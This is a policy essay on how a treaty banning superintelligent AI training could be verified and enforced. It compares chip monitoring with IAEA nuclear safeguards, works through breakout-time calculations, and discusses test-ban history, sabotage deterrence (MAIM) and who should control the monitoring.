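Iran is the best current example of what happens when inspectors lose access. Before June 2025, they visited its nuclear facilities almost daily. They last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That stock would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview cited in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that it could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran chose to make them.

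On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Iran stopped cooperating after the 12-day war. In September it agreed to let inspectors into undamaged sites, but halted that arrangement after the UN reimposed sanctions. A second war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

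In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of counts, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know where 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is. Inspectors had not verified the highly enriched stock for about 17 months, although its conversion time would be a few weeks at most.

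The IAEA has never inspected the new plant at Isfahan. It says it does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026) reports that satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stores uranium, but satellite images can't show what is inside the tunnels. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, so satellites presumably haven't provided all the information it wants.

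None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people believed the stock was still near Isfahan. But the agency can report a country simply because it can't verify compliance, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By late November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Iran blamed continuing American threats. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026) also gives Iran's argument that the United States might use inspectors' information to choose targets. ABNA24 is a partisan Iranian outlet, but it is a reasonable source for the official position.

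In this case, the monitoring of declared sites stopped because it depended on Iran's consent and on nobody attacking the sites. It had not missed a theft. Once it stopped, the earlier inspections showed only what Iran had possessed in June 2025.

### How AI chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. The IAEA distinguishes places that process loose material, where some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal, from places that hold whole items such as fuel assemblies, where MUF should be zero. Chips are items, and each can have a serial number. If 100,000 chips enter a data centre and inspectors later find 99,000, measurement error can't explain the difference.

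The count has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a treaty defined a significant quantity as 1,000 H100s, which could reach MIRI's training limit in a month. The world's stock in January 2026 would have contained at least 15,000 significant quantities, so one would be a far smaller share of the total than 8 kilograms is of a year's output at the plant in the example. The bigger difficulty is that nobody counted most existing chips when they were new. North Korea's first declaration posed a similar problem, but americium in plutonium helps inspectors date it, and chips have no equivalent that shows when their owners first used them.

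The supply of chips also favours a verifier. Many countries mine uranium, and Pakistan's smuggling network showed that centrifuge parts could come from ordinary workshops. By contrast, only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors under a ban could be in their factories before a cheater had time to build new factories.

Hidden chips also use more electricity than hidden centrifuges. Modern centrifuges need roughly 250 megawatt-hours to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. Spread over a year, that averages less than 30 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100 chips and their cooling use. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would use around 2 megawatts. Satellites might still miss it, but it would be easier to detect than a small enrichment plant.

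Inside a declared site, compliance is much harder to verify for AI chips than for nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium in a sealed container can't also be in a bomb, so inspectors who find it there know it isn't being used in a weapon. A chip can be used for forbidden training without leaving its rack, so inspectors could count the chips every day and still miss a violation.

Safeguards have a closer parallel in what the agency calls misuse, such as putting undeclared uranium into a reactor and removing it later with plutonium inside. An enrichment plant can also be misused, because its centrifuges can make a different product without being moved. But making bomb material usually requires changing how the centrifuges are connected, and the more highly enriched uranium sheds particles that inspectors can find. A data centre, by contrast, can switch from serving customers to training by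 running different software.

Chip telemetry is also weaker evidence than uranium particles. Inspectors can collect the particles years later, divide the sample between laboratories and let the accused country test its own share. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at three undeclared places in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them. The IAEA later concluded that these places had belonged to a programme that ended in the early 2000s, so the traces had lasted for well over a decade. A chip's power draw can be measured only while the chip is working, so inspectors lose the evidence if nobody records it then or if the operator can alter the record.

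Taps that store hashes of network traffic would create an artificial trace of this kind. They could let an inspector check last year's work, but only at a site where someone had installed them beforehand. If an undeclared data centre had finished its run and wiped its drives, the chips might be the only evidence left.

A nuclear programme may also have to test a bomb, and explosions are hard to hide. Baker describes a network of 300 stations that monitor shock waves and sample the air, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A developer can test a powerful AI model inside the building where it was trained, with no outward sign.

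A violator can also copy a trained model. If Iran admitted inspectors, they could weigh its uranium and compare the total with the earlier figure of 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors who regained access to a data centre after 17 months could recount the chips, but a model trained in the meantime might be on a few drives anywhere in the world. Recovering stolen plutonium deprives the thief of material for a bomb, but destroying one copy of a model would not show that it was the only one.

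### Which programme moves faster

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain the forbidden capability once it starts cheating. A country that has to build its own enrichment plant or reactor needs years. One that already has highly enriched uranium may need only weeks to make the metal parts, though it must then assemble a working weapon.

Getting enough chips is the slow part of violating an AI ban. A government that already has them could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month or less. The IAEA took 37 months to reach a formal conclusion about Syria's reactor after first hearing of it. In that time, 1,000 H100s could perform almost 40 training runs of that size.

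A developer that broke the limit might still have to go through many failed experiments and use far more computing before it built a superintelligence. The time this would take is uncertain and would shrink as training methods improved, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a basic bomb changes very little.

The agency can therefore rely on monthly or even yearly visits, which an AI inspectorate could not. At a declared data centre, the inspectorate would need continuous monitoring or records that nobody can rewrite. It would have to find the chips at hidden sites before training started, since it might have only weeks once training was under way.

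### Baker's lessons and how far they go

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, was cautiously hopeful about AI treaties. He considered rules for training on thousands of specialised chips, with verification mechanisms built into the chips, such as an activity log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. He concluded that the main foreseeable obstacles could become no worse than those governments had already overcome in nuclear arms control, but only after substantial preparation. Researchers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could easily extend.

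Money should not be the main obstacle. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, which would buy fewer than 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. Adding secure mechanisms to the chips would cost extra, and he had no firm figure for that.

His advice to start small comes from the agency's history. Its first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to all of a country's declared facilities, and after the failure in Iraq they began to cover undeclared ones. The agency made changes fairly quickly when its existing powers allowed them. But the Additional Protocol needed each country's approval, which took years, and many countries still haven't accepted it.

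According to the explanations Baker collected, the negotiators designed the basic agreement around declared facilities because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and thought few countries could build a whole nuclear industry alone. They also believed that governments would reject far-reaching inspections. Some of these assumptions were reasonable at the time but soon became outdated. A treaty that relied on today's chip shortage to rule out secret data centres could go wrong in the same way.

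Baker's history also supports a less hopeful reading. Governments accepted stronger inspections only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. The delay was not catastrophic because Iraq had not succeeded and one more nuclear power would not have ended the world. If MIRI's team is right that one uncontrolled superintelligence would end the world, an AI inspectorate would need the power to investigate hidden sites from its first day. Judging by the nuclear experience, governments are unlikely to grant that power so soon.

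The Additional Protocol's good record is also based on very few tests. Baker finds no known major failures under it, but almost no known attempts to cheat. Iran is his one exception, and the traces inspectors found there turned out to have been left long before. Even if that counted as one success in one attempt, the detection rate could still be as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

In later work, Baker and colleagues trust the technology less and rely on people for half of their verification layers. This fits the nuclear cases, in which people and spies exposed most of the secret sites. But a tip is of limited use to inspectors who can't act on it. Baker sees the Additional Protocol as valuable mainly because inspectors who hear about a suspicious building can ask to go in and take samples, then give other governments evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a foreign spy agency.

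## What rivals would reveal, and what follows a violation

An inspector searching a building for a banned AI project may also learn how advanced the host's permitted work is, or which power line a saboteur could cut. Governments therefore have to decide how much to reveal before they know whether anyone will cheat. They also have to decide in advance how they would respond to proof of cheating, since a violator might need only months to finish the project.

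### Proving compliance without helping an enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that could respond with war or an arms build-up. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or arm than keep the deal.

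Inspectors need enough access to detect violations, but the same access can let them learn enough to make an attack tempting. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose deterrence needs a 70 percent chance of detection. If an attack became tempting only when access gave inspectors more than an 85 percent chance, any access that gave them between 70 and 85 percent would work. If it became tempting at 60 percent, no level of access would both deter violations and be safe.

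They find that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than if there had been no deal. This is less reassuring for a country that leads in AI, because it would already have given up some of its lead by stopping.

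Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took Saddam's refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

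A narrower test can ease the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The treaty the two sides eventually signed relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

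In Coe and Vaynman's cases, the trade-off appeared in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

AI data centres look like a fairly hard case for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control, and Daley uses their work to compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big data centre is about as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses. An inspector who checked its training runs might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power for war.

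### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 test-ban talks, the dispute over inspections was whether to allow three a year, as Moscow offered, or seven, as Washington wanted. Earlier offers support Daley's view that both numbers were political, because no discovery about earthquakes could explain how the offers changed. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20, and withdrew the idea of any inspections in November 1961. By December 1962, Khrushchev was again offering two or three. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that he withdrew those too, on 15 July 1963.

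A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American history, says Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections. Arthur Dean, the negotiator said to have made it, said he had suggested eight to ten, in informal talks without an interpreter. In a letter archived by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy told Khrushchev that eight to ten was already far fewer than the 12 to 20 demanded earlier, and that he had hoped Moscow would move too.

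Kennedy also had to satisfy the Senate. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked at the agency, agrees with Kennedy that senators would never approve two or three inspections after the government had recently asked for 20. The earlier bargaining position had become the number thought necessary for safety. Khrushchev also faced critics, in the military and the Politburo, and often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying.

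The number of inspections mattered less than what inspectors could do with each one. Suppose seismographs left 50 tremors a year unexplained and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, they would have a 6 percent chance of reaching it in three visits and a 14 percent chance in seven. If better instruments narrowed the list to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. In January 1963, American and British negotiators offered to accept fewer inspections if they were better ones, but the Soviet side would discuss only the number.

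The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving underground tests out of the eventual treaty removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. The Americans began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests the same month they signed it. An AI treaty that covered only the biggest data centres might be similarly easy to sign, but developers would have a similar reason to move their work to whatever it left out.

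### Whether better detection makes secrets harder to keep

Daley argues that AI could trap negotiators in a loop. A government afraid of what its rival might infer from monitoring data will share less of it. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the original fear.

Better AI increases the risk that monitoring will expose a laboratory's secrets, because the software that detects a banned training run can also extract secrets from the same records. A rival might learn from a series of summary reports how often the laboratory runs experiments. By combining the reports with data on its power use, hiring and purchases, the rival might also work out when its next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools.

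The strongest answer is to limit the information that leaves an inspected site, as Cankaya's system of hashes and short verdicts is meant to do. If inspectors checked 300 records a month and got a yes or no for each, a year's verdicts would contain at most 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes. A one-terabyte model is about two billion times bigger, so nobody could steal it through the verdicts. A few bits could still confirm a guess about a rival's methods, but the design greatly weakens Daley's argument as it applies to routine checks at declared sites.

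It is less helpful once something goes wrong. Cankaya expects the two sides to agree on a procedure in which each further step of an investigation discloses more. The secrets at risk therefore depend partly on the number of false alarms, which better detection can reduce. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, requiring a second sign cut false alarms from about 120 a year to five. That would spare innocent operators more than a hundred intrusive investigations a year, the reverse of what Daley fears.

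His argument is stronger for undeclared sites. No privacy device can filter what a rival learns from satellites, informants and stolen documents, and a search for hidden chips has to cover places where people do unrelated secret work. Daley himself recommends "filterability", which means the inspected side can check that monitors learn only whether it complies. He cites work that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

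Daley's warning about domestic politics also still holds. In the test-ban debate, some experts pointed out that it was physically possible to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that best suited a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating this way would be. Arguments about disguised training runs could go the same way. Daley suggests that rivals jointly test detection methods against agreed threats before they negotiate the treaty. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

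### Noticing, confirming, deciding and acting

A system that catches a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". For a response to come in time,

breakout time > time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act.

If a violator had 10,000 hidden H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all its experiments and training, its breakout time would be about 174 days. The FLOP figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would really need.

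Assume also that its rivals have the same chance of noticing the project each day and take 60 days on average. They then need 45 days to confirm the violation, 30 to decide what to do and 20 to do it. The average total is 155 days, which seems to leave 19 to spare. But the time to notice varies, and they would have to notice within the first 79 days. The chance of that is

1 − e^(−79/60) ≈ 73%.

The table shows how the chance of acting in time changes with project size, and what would happen if governments cut the last three delays from 95 days to 40.

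| Hidden H100s | Breakout time | Chance with a 95-day response | Chance with a 40-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 347 days | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 174 days | 73% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 87 days | 0% | 54% |

Against a violator with 20,000 chips, rivals with the slower response would be too late even if they noticed the project on its first day. Halving the computing needed for training would help the violator as much as doubling its chips. The table somewhat understates rivals' chances of stopping large projects, because they would probably notice those sooner.

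Deciding could easily take longer than 30 days. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Goodby's account lends this some support. In June 1963, American sensors picked up what might have been a Soviet nuclear test in the atmosphere. No treaty yet banned such tests, but the talks were at a delicate stage, and Kennedy took the British prime minister's advice to say nothing.

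Intelligence agencies have another reason to hesitate before revealing evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that the cheat can work out where the evidence came from, which may leave the state unable to detect the next violation. Freezing a suspicious cluster at once would at least give governments more time to decide.

### Finished and stolen models

The deadline is strict because a finished model is easy to copy. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Bombing the data centre the next day would destroy the chips but leave any copy already sent elsewhere intact.

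Running it might not take much hardware either. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the whole model, and MIRI's draft treaty would not require a cluster of that size to be registered. Rivals could still limit how many copies the violator ran by seizing its larger clusters. This would help a lot if the danger came from millions of copies working together, but much less if one copy could do serious harm.

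Someone who stole the weights of a dangerous model would not need to train it, so breakout time would shrink to the time it took to copy the weights and find some chips. No plausible inspection system could confirm a theft and organise a response that quickly. A ban therefore has to stop people from making dangerous models, and any powerful models it permits need very good protection against theft.

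A violator may also be able to resume a run that was stopped partway, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. If rivals destroyed the 10,000 chips on day 120, a violator with a recent copy and a second cluster of the same size would need only another 54 days to finish. The response therefore has to deprive the violator of chips as well as interrupt the run.

### What rivals could do to a violator

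The mildest response is to demand an inspection. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would allow challenge inspections within 24 hours when there is credible concern. Moving thousands of chips in a day would be difficult, but someone could still delete files. If the host refuses, or inspectors find a violation, the team proposes escalating through sanctions and cyberattacks to seizing or disabling the hardware.

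Cutting off chips and cloud services comes early on most lists of responses because it is easy to impose and can be reversed. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, which would end a project that used rented chips. A cutoff would do little to a hidden cluster that the violator already owned, since those chips would keep working for years. Daley's suggestions, more inspections and the loss of market access, are also better at deterring a violation than at stopping one.

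Broader sanctions are slower still. They failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme over many years, and an AI violator may need only one year. Sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them, especially if the violator was the United States or China. A threat to cut trade with either might not be believable unless governments had written it into law beforehand.

Rivals could instead resume the race. This threat is credible because each can carry it out alone, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a state complies largely because it fears losing a beneficial agreement. But rivals that had complied would start months behind, and their hurried projects would bring back the danger the ban was meant to prevent. The MIRI team expects members to abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop an illegal project, so a single serious violation could end the ban.

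Sabotage can work within days if the attacker already has access. A spy could corrupt the training data, or a hacker could shut down the cooling. But using that access usually reveals it, and the violator can repair the damage. A military attack would destroy the chips more reliably, but only if the attacker knew where they all were. Against a nuclear power, it could also start a disaster that far outweighs the benefit of delaying AI.

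### Threatening sabotage in advance

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively tries to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

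Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to explain this sequence to each other beforehand and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

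Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers' essay on the proposal's "observability problem" warns that states could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Unlike a nuclear strike, a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial progress until quite late. MIRI researchers have similarly argued that a red line must be clear and far enough from the danger to leave time for a response.

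The other main objection is escalation. A government that lost a data centre to sabotage might retaliate, and its rival couldn't be sure the retaliation would stop at data centres. Expecting sabotage would also give each side a reason to hide, scatter or bury its chips, which would make both sides' intentions harder to judge. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, each side can leave the other's weapons alone as long as nobody fires.

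Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They treat the automation of AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people, as the main thing to deter, and argue that governments can make red lines clearer by talking to each other. They think deterrence can work despite some ambiguity, and that the risk of escalation has to be weighed against the risk of letting a rival race to superintelligence unopposed.

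The reply is reasonable about ambiguity, since a government that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. It is less convincing about mistakes, because companies already use AI in their research and are likely to approach full automation gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A ban with a numerical limit and inspections would provide two things MAIM lacks: an agreed line and a way to check a suspicion before attacking. Governments might still need to threaten sabotage if a violator ignored every other measure.

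### Countries outside the ban, and military exemptions

A ban that only the leaders observe would gain limited time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the existing frontier, not superintelligence.

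Countries outside the agreement could also give members a place to cheat. A company might move its forbidden research to a country with no inspectors, perhaps with its home government's quiet approval. The MIRI team would therefore extend its research ban to work that members' citizens did abroad. Researchers who moved to escape the ban would risk arrest, while former AI developers could get paid positions in safer research. The paid positions seem easier to defend than the arrests, and they would make it harder for a country with few experts of its own to recruit them.

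The team's proposal allows force against anyone who makes a credible attempt at superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. This is consistent with the belief that one such system could kill everyone. But force would be hard to justify to a country that had promised nothing and thought the danger was exaggerated, particularly if the countries threatening it had the most chips. Members that leave would have to help neutralise their large clusters over 12 months. In the worked case, that is more than twice as long as a violator with 10,000 chips needs, so a country that announced its departure and then refused to cooperate would be an emergency.

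Military exemptions would leave a gap in the agreement. Armed forces will want to keep inspectors away from classified data centres, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a precedent. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that this was necessary to get a deal, since access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

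The same compromise would be more dangerous for AI. Bombs need nuclear material, which inspectors could track at civilian plants, but a military data centre contains everything a forbidden run needs. A classified site with 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. If governments insisted on an exemption, they could at least declare the number of exempt chips and keep it small. Rivals should then add those chips to any hidden ones when estimating breakout time. In the table, adding 5,000 exempt chips to 5,000 hidden ones would cut that time from 347 days to 174.

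### Power over the monitoring

Whoever runs the monitoring would know where the world's AI chips are and could stop people from using them. They could use that power for much more than preventing superintelligence. An official could leak a competitor's plans, delay approval for a disliked company's work, or threaten to cut off a small country's computing during an unrelated trade dispute. The American use of inspections in Iraq shows that this is a realistic worry even when the inspectors work for the United Nations.

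MIRI's draft would initially put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. MIRI favours a small council because fewer governments would have to agree before the rules could change. The worked case supports this, since every extra week of deciding helps the violator. But two governments that could see everyone else's computing could easily favour themselves, and countries outside the council would have less reason to trust its verdict against one of them.

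The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in the test-ban talks. Washington wanted a single administrator to head the worldwide detection system, while Moscow wanted a three-man body that wouldn't favour either side. By mid-1961 Moscow was also insisting on a veto over inspections, which would have let it protect its secrets but also hide any tests it carried out.

An AI treaty could divide power among three bodies, with one holding the monitoring records, another ordering inspections and a third hearing appeals. No single government would appoint the heads of all three. A short freeze might need only one body's approval, so that it could happen within a day, while sanctions or seizure would need all three. Daley also wants monitors to limit how long they keep data and to give the inspected side evidence of how they handled it. These rules would protect companies and smaller countries from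 ordinary abuse, but they would offer much less protection if the United States and China agreed to ignore them.
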